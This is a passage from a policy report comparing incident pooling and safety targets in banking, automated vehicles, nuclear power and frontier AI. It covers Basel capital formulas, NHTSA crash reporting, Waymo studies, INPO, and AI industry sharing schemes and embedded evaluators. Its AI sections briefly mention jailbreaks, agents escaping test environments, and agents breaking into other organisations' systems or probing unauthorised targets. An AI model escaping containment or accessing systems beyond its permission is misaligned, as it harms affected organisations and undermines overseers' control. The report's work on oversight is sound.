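Pooled loss data also omit the circumstances of each loss. Ames and colleagues give the example of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that several banks rigged. The resulting fines entered the pool unlabeled. They could raise the capital requirement of a bank that had never helped to set the rate, and that bank would have trouble proving that they were irrelevant.

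Even with full information, a loss may fit more than one of the shared categories. A fine for rigging LIBOR, for example, could count as internal fraud or as an improper business practice. A model estimates each category separately, so the same fine might barely affect the capital figure in one category and hugely increase it in another.

### Missing small losses and banks of different sizes

The €20,000 minimum saves banks from reporting thousands of trivial losses, but it distorts the averages. Suppose a bank has 80 losses below the minimum, averaging €5,000, and 20 above it, averaging €100,000. The true average is €24,000, while the average in the pool is €100,000. A modeler who treated the pool as complete would greatly overestimate the typical loss and underestimate how often losses occur.

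Modelers usually correct for the losses missing below the pool's minimum size by fitting a curve to the losses above it while allowing for the share that should fall below. That share depends on the shape they assume for the curve where the pool has no data. Banks also use different minimums when recording their own losses. A credit card company may want a very low one because small frauds add up, so its internal data won't match the pooled data without adjustment.

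Scaling is harder. If a bank with €40 billion of income loses €1 billion, what would a similar event cost a bank with €2 billion of income? A common type of formula is

scaled loss = original loss × (small bank's income / large bank's income)^*k*

where *k* measures how strongly losses depend on size. If *k* is 1, losses are proportional to income and the smaller bank's loss is €50 million. If *k* is 0, size makes no difference and the loss is still €1 billion. At *k* = 0.25 it is about €470 million. The modeler therefore has to estimate *k* from data, which requires knowing how large the bank behind each loss was. The records that Ames and colleagues describe showed only the region, line of business and type of event. The anonymity that persuaded banks to share their losses thus also made those losses harder to scale.

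### What one extreme loss does

Operational losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous events account for much of the total. This matters far more for a 99.9% estimate than for an average.

In this invented example, a pool covers 500 bank-years, or roughly 65 banks for eight years. The average annual loss is €100 million and the worst is €400 million. With so few years, the simplest estimate of the 99.9% level is the worst year on record, €400 million. Adding one more bank-year with a loss of €5 billion raises the average by 10%, to about €110 million, but raises the 99.9% estimate to €5 billion, more than twelve times what it was.

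Real models fit a curve instead of taking the worst year, which makes the jump smaller. For example, a modeler might assume that the chance of a large loss exceeding *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*α*, where *m* is the smallest loss that counts as large. A lower *α* means a heavier tail. The standard estimate of *α* is the number of large losses divided by the sum of ln(*x*/*m*) over those losses.

If *m* is €10 million and the natural logarithms of 20 large losses, each divided by *m*, add up to 10, then *α* is 2. One more loss of €550 million adds about 4 to the sum and lowers *α* to 21/14, or 1.5.

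| | Before the added loss (*α* = 2) | After it (*α* = 1.5) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average large loss, *mα*/(*α* − 1) | €20 million | €30 million | 50% |
| 99.9% level of a large loss, *m* × 1,000^(1/*α*) | €316 million | €1 billion | 216% |

Pooling gives a modeler more data, but even a large pool is small for estimating very rare losses. To show with 95% confidence that a loss of a certain size happens less than once in 1,000 bank-years, regulators would need about 3,000 bank-years without one. Collecting that much data from eighty banks would take more than 37 years, and the banks would all have to face the same risk. The estimation is easier for the US reactor index, which combines each plant's data with an industry-wide starting estimate, because it estimates an average failure rate rather than the worst outcome in a thousand years.

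### Why regulators withdrew the models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the AMA. It cited the approach's complexity and the wide range of modeling practices, which made results hard to compare and reduced confidence in banks' reported capital ratios. An investor could not tell whether a bank with a low requirement had lower risks or a more favorable model.

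Some modelers had also lost confidence in AMA models. In *Even for me, AMA models are too complicated*, a modeler complains that every arbitrary adjustment makes a model less credible, and that little credibility is left by the final figure. The modeler was still struggling to model the bank's own losses and had not yet added any external data.

Ames and colleagues proposed keeping bank models, but regulators would fix the shape of the tail using data from many banks, and each bank would set only the scale from its own losses. In the example above, a fixed *α* of 2 would have kept the 99.9% level at €316 million. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, also wanted to standardize the models instead of abolishing them. The committee decided that a single formula was better.

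### The replacement formula

The formula adopted in December 2017 has two parts, summarized in *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. The first part is a baseline that grows with the bank's business. The bank averages a measure of its income over three years, then takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that.

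The second part is a multiplier based on the bank's own losses:

multiplier = ln(*e* − 1 + (*L*/*B*)^0.8)

Here *B* is the baseline and *L* is 15 times the bank's average annual loss over the past ten years. If *L* equals *B*, the multiplier is 1.

A bank with an income measure of €10 billion has a baseline of 12% of the first €1 billion plus 15% of the other €9 billion, or €1.47 billion. If its losses average €98 million a year, *L* is also €1.47 billion, and the bank needs that much capital. Doubling its losses would raise the requirement by 24%, to about €1.82 billion, and halving them would reduce it by about 17%.

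Losses at other banks no longer affect the calculation. One extra loss of €1 billion in ten years would raise the bank's requirement by the same amount, about 24%, but would not change its competitors' requirements.

### The objection about incentives

In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), risk staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse tested the 2016 version of the formula. They found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk, and argued that it failed to connect managers' actions with capital requirements. For instance, if a bank installs better fraud controls, its income does not fall and its past losses remain in the ten-year average, so it may wait years for its capital requirement to fall.

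This is a weakness, but the AMA had a similar one. A large loss often led banks across the industry to fix the fault that had caused it, yet it also raised the capital figures in their models. Ames and colleagues describe the result as a regime in which capital only went up. A bank could in principle get credit for better controls through the fourth kind of information, but Ames and colleagues thought required capital was tied too closely to statistical results for this to have much influence.

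Sands, who had run the bank Standard Chartered, and colleagues concluded that neither method gave managers much reason to improve. Both methods were backward-looking. In their data on publicly reported losses, the median time from the start of an event to its publication or settlement was six years, so a bank could be holding extra capital because of the conduct of managers who had left. They also noted that a large loss uses up a bank's capital and, under the new formula, raises the amount it must hold at the same time.

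One proposal was a separate reserve that a bank could draw on after a large loss, with a plan to refill it. Its size would depend on the bank's scale, on models for the few types of loss suited to modelling, and on the regulator's judgment of the bank's controls. Including the regulator's judgment would reward managers sooner for improvements, but banks would probably dispute it because it would be harder to check than a formula.

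### Adoption by December 2026

The EU has applied the new approach since January 2025, and the UK plans to start on January 1, 2027. Both use the baseline but fix the multiplier at 1, as the Basel standard allows. A European bank's capital requirement for operational risk therefore depends on its size and type of business, not on its own losses. This makes the objection about incentives stronger than against the Basel version. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* finds that national changes to the wider reforms have produced material differences between countries, although regulators wanted comparable results.

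The US still has the AMA in its rules. The largest banks calculate their overall capital requirements under two frameworks and must meet the stricter result, according to *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026) from the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks. In March 2026 the OCC and two other agencies proposed removing the advanced approaches. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes an operational risk requirement that depends on business volume, with adjustments for activities such as investment management that have shown lower operational risk.

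Critics warn that lower capital could increase the risk to the financial system, according to American Banker's *Banks get operational risk relief in Basel proposal*. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

### Targets for rare, very large losses

Banks continued to pool loss data after the Basel Committee decided to end the Advanced Measurement Approach. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* now has more than 80 participating banks, and its records cover over €500 billion of losses. Banks use the data to compare themselves with their peers and to develop scenarios, neither of which requires agreeing on how much a bank would lose in its worst year in a thousand.

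The problem arose because the pooled data were too sparse to support an estimate at the 99.9% level. Ames and colleagues suggested calculating capital at a lower level, such as 95%, and multiplying the result by a factor that regulators choose. In the example with 20 large losses, adding the extra loss raises the 95% estimate by 65%, from about €45 million to €74 million, compared with a 216% increase at the 99.9% level.

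The uncertainty would then lie in the factor. Scaling from the 95% level to the 99.9% level would require multiplying by about 7 if *α* is 2 and by about 14 if it is 1.5, and regulators could not tell from the data which is right. But they would make that choice once, in public, for every bank, whereas under the AMA each bank made it privately and had a financial interest in the lower number. A regulator of AI developers would have the same difficulty if it tried to derive a limit for catastrophes from a pool of mostly minor incidents.

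## Automated vehicles, mandatory crash reports and the human benchmark

Automated driving has the most developed mandatory pool of incident reports of any use of AI. More than a hundred companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The reports leave out mileage, but researchers have calculated a crash rate for Waymo, a robotaxi company that voluntarily publishes its mileage. Britain instead first set a safety target, in a 2024 law that requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government is still working out how to apply that standard.

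### What companies must report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names. In May 2026 there were 106 of them, including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

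Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems by the 15th of the following month. This version took effect on June 16, 2025, and relaxed several requirements:

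| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, hospital treatment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | Report all of them | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Months with nothing to report | Confirm this to NHTSA | No report |
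| Crashes that involve several listed companies | Each company reports | One report is usually enough |

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the reasons for these changes. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends to meet the one-day deadline, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Duplicate reports sometimes caused confusion. Without the monthly confirmations, however, a company that had no crashes now looks the same as one that failed to report them.

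NHTSA updates the public data every month. A company can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. The description often explains how a crash happened, so withholding it makes the data much less useful to other companies.

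### Crashes without miles

Waymo's vehicles drove about 70,000 miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2022, and 13.5 million in 2024. Even with no change in safety, their crash count there would have risen almost 200-fold.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by car insurers, wanted companies to report their monthly mileage by location. Virginia's transport department, VDOT, also asked for mileage. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade body, complained that the data was of limited use without mileage, but it did not ask NHTSA to collect it and opposed continuing the order in its current form.

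NHTSA refused to require companies to report mileage under its crash-reporting order. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects that was not designed for comparing companies. The agency said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden, and that it could still request mileage during an investigation. It also rejected near-miss reports because of the extra work.

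This position is reasonable for finding defects, because an engineer who suspects a braking fault learns more from the details of three similar crashes than from a crash rate. The argument about burden is weaker, at least for robotaxis. Their operators already track their vehicles closely, and reporting mileage for each city would take little time compared with the two hours NHTSA allows for each crash report. Carmakers would find it harder to collect mileage from customers' cars, but they could do it. To study driver assistance systems, MITRE (2025) used mileage pooled by several manufacturers, some of it from data links in the cars and some from visits to dealers.

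The 2025 change also makes trends harder to read, because the number of minor crash reports should fall even if the vehicles are no safer. NHTSA recognizes this type of problem, since it defended the 30-second rule partly by arguing that changing it could make reports harder to compare with earlier ones. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to add mileage data.

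### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports, built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, and compared the rates for eleven types of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rate was 92% lower for injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% lower for those involving cyclists.

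IIHS researchers checked Waymo's record independently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed them down:

1. They removed duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents.
2. They excluded incidents away from public roads, incidents with a human driving and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm touching a car. Two more had incomplete descriptions, so 736 remained.
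3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged that 159 crashes, or 22%, would or might have been reported.
4. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of those vehicles had no human driver.

Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of about 4 per million miles in the same urban areas. Chance alone could have produced anywhere from about 49 to 82 crashes, so the reduction could reasonably be between 60% and 76%. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

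This is good evidence that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers on the roads they used. The two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. The result can't be extended to other companies, because Waymo is the only one with a public safety record of this kind, which it chose to publish. The IIHS researchers found that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was involved in 50 crashes that people might have reported to the police, and Zoox in 10, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

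### Which human driver?

A human benchmark depends heavily on which crashes people report. US drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of those with injuries. Robotaxi companies report many more of theirs, so a simple comparison would make robotaxis look worse than they are. One solution is to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues point out that this assumes the unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies report.

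The researchers' own solution depends on judgment. For each crash, at least two of the three had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have reported it, and they discussed the remaining cases. If they had counted 96 crashes instead of 64, Waymo's advantage would have fallen from 68% to about 52%, a large change but not enough to reverse the finding. They also consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow, because somebody has to read every description.

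Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers also varied by city. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. A single national target could be easy to meet in one city and hard in another. The human figures also covered whole urban areas at all hours, whereas Waymo served only parts of these areas. If dense city centers have more crashes per mile, the comparison may understate how safe Waymo is.

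The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but it is a low standard for a machine that cannot get drunk or tired. Developers of AI agents lack even an average human rate to compare against, because few employers count how often their staff exceed their permissions.

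### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

The US had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Under the 3/n formula, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in its federal data, but this proves little because 50 million miles at the national rate would bring an average of only 0.6 deaths, and none about 55% of the time.

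Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count of Waymo's fatal crashes would normally include it, just as the human figures include drivers who were not at fault.

At the national death rate, 271 million miles would result in about 3.3 deaths on average. A fleet no safer than average would have one death or none about 16% of the time, so a single death wouldn't show whether a fleet is safer. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would need about 1.6 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* put Waymo's pace in March 2026 at more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, 1.6 billion miles would take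 nearly eight years, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

These figures are rough. The national rate includes rural roads and motorcycles, and it counts each death once, whereas a tally of vehicles in fatal crashes counts a two-car crash twice. The software will also change many times over eight years, so the early miles may be poor evidence about the vehicles on the road at the end. Airbag deployments and serious injuries are common enough to measure sooner. A regulator could set a target for them, but would have to assume that deaths would fall as well.

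### Missing, incomplete and late reports

The duty to report starts only when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly to include unverified claims and media reports, but a company can still fail to hear about a crash. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other a month later when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data link to transmit crash information.

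Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to report any crash they have the technical means to detect. The same requirement would matter for AI agents, because a developer that kept poor logs could otherwise have little to report.

The worst car crashes may be the ones most likely to be missing from the records, whereas at Network Rail it was minor injuries. Senator Markey's office warns that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that Tesla's vehicles use to send data, in which case the company's automatic system receives nothing. Police and news reports should reveal many of these crashes but may not show that driver assistance was on.

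Cruise knew about its most serious crash, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the most important fact, that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and that November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

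The omission would not have affected Cruise's crash rate, since the crash counted once either way. But it hid that the vehicle had moved again with a person underneath, which engineers needed to know to prevent a repeat. A regulator that only counted reports would have missed the omission.

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's late crash reports, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*. The agency had identified numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

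NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), on September 25 and wrote to the company again on October 10. No outcome appears to have become public in the year since.

The order sets a maximum penalty of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report filed 90 days late could therefore cost a company up to $2.5 million, more than Cruise paid in both cases combined. These sums are small for a large carmaker unless NHTSA penalizes many reports together. Losing public trust hurt Cruise much more than the penalties did. Teoh and colleagues describe the dragging crash as one of two that were enough to shut down companies' self-driving programs.

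### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024. It requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government sought evidence on how to describe and measure that standard. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government published a draft with ten principles in June 2026 and that the consultation closed on September 9. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

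The standard is stricter than one based on the average human driver, but harder to turn into a number. Suppose people average 4 crashes per million miles, and drunk, tired and reckless drivers cover 5% of the miles but have 25% of the crashes. The other drivers have 3 crashes in 0.95 million miles, or about 3.2 per million. A vehicle with a rate of 3.5 would have a lower crash rate than the average driver but a higher one than careful drivers. To calculate the real figure, a regulator would need to know how many miles careful drivers cover, which crash records do not include.

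A crash rate also doesn't measure everything people expect of a careful driver. A fleet could crash much less often than people do and still make a mistake that almost no careful driver would make, such as moving off with an injured person under the car. The regulator would need to examine individual incidents as well as the fleet's crash rate.

In Britain, the transport secretary will use the principles to decide whether to authorize a vehicle and to evaluate the fleet's performance every year. If a vehicle no longer meets the requirements, the secretary can change, suspend or withdraw its authorization. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame, much as aviation accident investigators do.

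None of this has been tested in practice. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicles as automated under an earlier law from 2018. Britain therefore has no operating experience from authorized vehicles, and its first decisions will probably have to rely on trials, simulations and records from other countries. American crash reports could help, but for most companies they would come without figures for miles driven.

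## Safety pools run by industry, from nuclear operators to AI developers

US nuclear plant owners have pooled their safety records since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which also sets industry-wide goals and inspects its members' plants. AI developers have begun to share safety information, and three of the largest are planning a standards body. They mostly share descriptions of dangers, with little data on how often things go wrong. They also have no regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to back their efforts.

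### Why plant owners founded INPO

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. No clear warning of the incident reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

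Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. Owners with good records suffered along with the owner of Three Mile Island, the plant damaged in an accident in March 1979. A presidential commission urged the industry to set safety standards and have plants independently evaluated, and the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because owners believed that one more serious accident could finish the industry.

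### How INPO works

INPO's staff review reports of events at each plant for problems that could recur elsewhere. They send warnings to all members and, after the most important events, recommend specific actions. INPO's inspection teams later check whether each plant has taken those actions.

INPO also runs the industry's database of equipment failures, which it took over and later improved under pressure from the regulator. In 1980 the NRC considered making owners report failures to a national database, but it put the plan aside when INPO offered to manage the database. On its maintenance rule visits in the mid-1990s, the NRC found that the records still contained few usable failure rates. In 1996 it proposed to require reliability data by law. The owners offered to supply the data voluntarily through a new INPO database, and the NRC again agreed. The Idaho National Laboratory's industry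 averages draw on this later data.

Members also report the same indicators, such as unplanned automatic scrams and the availability of safety systems. Since the 1980s INPO has worked with them to set industry-wide goals several years ahead. These goals are meant to give average plants something better to work towards, whereas the NRC uses its alarm level between green and white to identify plants that have fallen behind.

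INPO evaluates a plant by sending a team that includes experienced staff from other owners' plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and compares the plant with the best practice its members have seen. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives of the other companies at a private meeting, so a poor rating embarrasses the owner. It also costs the owner money, because the owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

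This resembles the league tables that contributed to the under-reporting of injuries at Network Rail, but an INPO rating depends heavily on what experienced outsiders see at the plant. A manager can more easily leave an injury out of a count than hide poor maintenance from a team that spends days on site.

### How much INPO achieved

US reactors had far fewer scrams at the end of the 1980s than at the start. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its own requirements in the same years and owners had a strong commercial interest in keeping their reactors running. Every US plant owner joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Because the ratings are secret, outside researchers also cannot check whether plants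 with poor ratings later improved.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had long known that the plant was poorly managed and had criticized it for years, but its managers did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. It took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left.

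INPO's secrecy has drawn the most persistent criticism. People who live near a plant cannot find out whether INPO has rated it poorly. INPO gives some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency keeps them confidential. The campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project sued to obtain them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold information that companies supply voluntarily and would not normally publish. INPO argues that plant staff speak more openly when their words will not appear in a newspaper or an enforcement file. That is plausible, given what happened to reporting at Network Rail, but secrecy means that the public has to trust the NRC to act when INPO fails.

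### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about the risks of their most capable models. The members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
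- threats, such as groups that try to steal or tamper with models
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or the ability to act autonomously.

Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes. Most are technical, such as testing models, detecting misuse and fixing security gaps. None mentions setting thresholds or targets, but one covers "internal policies, governance frameworks, and compliance procedures" on safety and security. A safety framework is an internal policy, so a member could probably use shared information to revise the capability thresholds in its framework. For example, if one member reported that a model had helped testers with a dangerous biological task earlier than expected, another could lower the capability level at which its stronger safeguards apply.

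Setting a target for incident rates would be much harder, because the three categories do not include the number of incidents or the number of runs. If one member reports a flaw that let its agents escape from a test environment, another member can check its own environment for the same flaw, much as the engineer in the maintenance rule pilot used other plants' experience to find a faulty transmitter. But the second member still cannot tell whether a rate of 0.2 escapes per 1,000 runs is good or bad. The Forum's agreement therefore resembles the nuclear databases of 1995 more than the averages that plants can use today.

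Regulators could not easily use the information either, since none of the nine purposes includes sharing it with them. The Frontier Model Forum is exploring ways to share information with government and wants to include more developers. It reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but gives no examples or figures.

### The Forum's case for voluntary near-miss reports

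The Forum wants to keep near misses in voluntary channels partly because companies share openly when they trust each other, and that trust erodes if a report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. If telling other developers about a near miss also meant having to report it to the government, a company's lawyers would tell its engineers to say less. The Forum also argues that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things, so the figures would not be comparable.

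NASA's confidential reporting system supports the first point, though such voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. The point about definitions is a reason to improve them. Voluntary reporting does not make companies count the same things, and because it is voluntary, some companies will also report less than others.

Aviation's other pool, ASIAS, gets much of its data from aircraft recorders, so nobody has to decide after each flight whether an event is worth reporting. As a compromise, AI developers could similarly agree to send automatic counts of blocked escape attempts and total runs to a neutral organization, but keep detailed accounts of individual near misses confidential, since these worry lawyers most.

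### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second group of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed a pool that would include near misses. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike. On August 4, 2026, it published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, helped write the draft. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

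Under the draft, members would report cases in which an AI system enters another organization's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorized. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report an attack even if its agent mistook a real target for a simulation. This closes a loophole, because developers often test agents in simulated networks and an agent can make this mistake.

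The draft sets these deadlines, including one for customers that Channel Dive describes:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security and legal constraints allow |
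| 90 days | Gives an update on what it has fixed |

Members would also preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, its tool use, and the permissions and credentials it held. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run on their own systems. If ten members had incidents caused by the same badly designed permission setting, SAFE could identify the setting as the common cause and give everyone a way to check for it.

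Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's reporting system, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. A flight recorder also covers uneventful flights, but the evidence that SAFE's draft would preserve comes from incidents, so it would not show how many agent runs went well. SAFE could fill this gap with fairly little effort by asking each member for its total number of runs.

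Unlike the NASA system, SAFE has no formal safe harbor, so a company's frank account of a break-in could be used against it in court. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged warnings about attackers, but the company is usually the victim in those warnings. In a SAFE report, it might be admitting that its own agent was the attacker.

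The larger gap is that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance, as Channel Dive pointed out in August, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted the draft. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", so nobody could compel the two companies to join.

### A standards body without a regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test the most powerful models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could slow the industry if necessary. US brokerage firms regulate themselves through FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

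OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that gives the body's tentative name and a planned launch by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The three companies had not said what action it could take against a member that broke the rules. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

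The companies first wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without it, the new AI body lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. US brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A developer that disliked a ruling by the AI body could presumably leave and keep selling its models.

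An incident reporting standard would be valuable even if the body had no other power. If the three companies used the same definition of an escape and counted runs the same way, their figures would be comparable for the first time. A regulator could later adopt the definition, much as the NRC endorsed the nuclear industry's own maintenance guideline.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access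 to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. If Anthropic does so, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs permission to publish.

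OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction matters because employees are often the first to know about a problem that nobody has written down.

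Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can order changes, while METR can only publish. An INPO team cannot order changes either, but its rating goes to the insurer and the other chief executives, and the NRC can close the plant.

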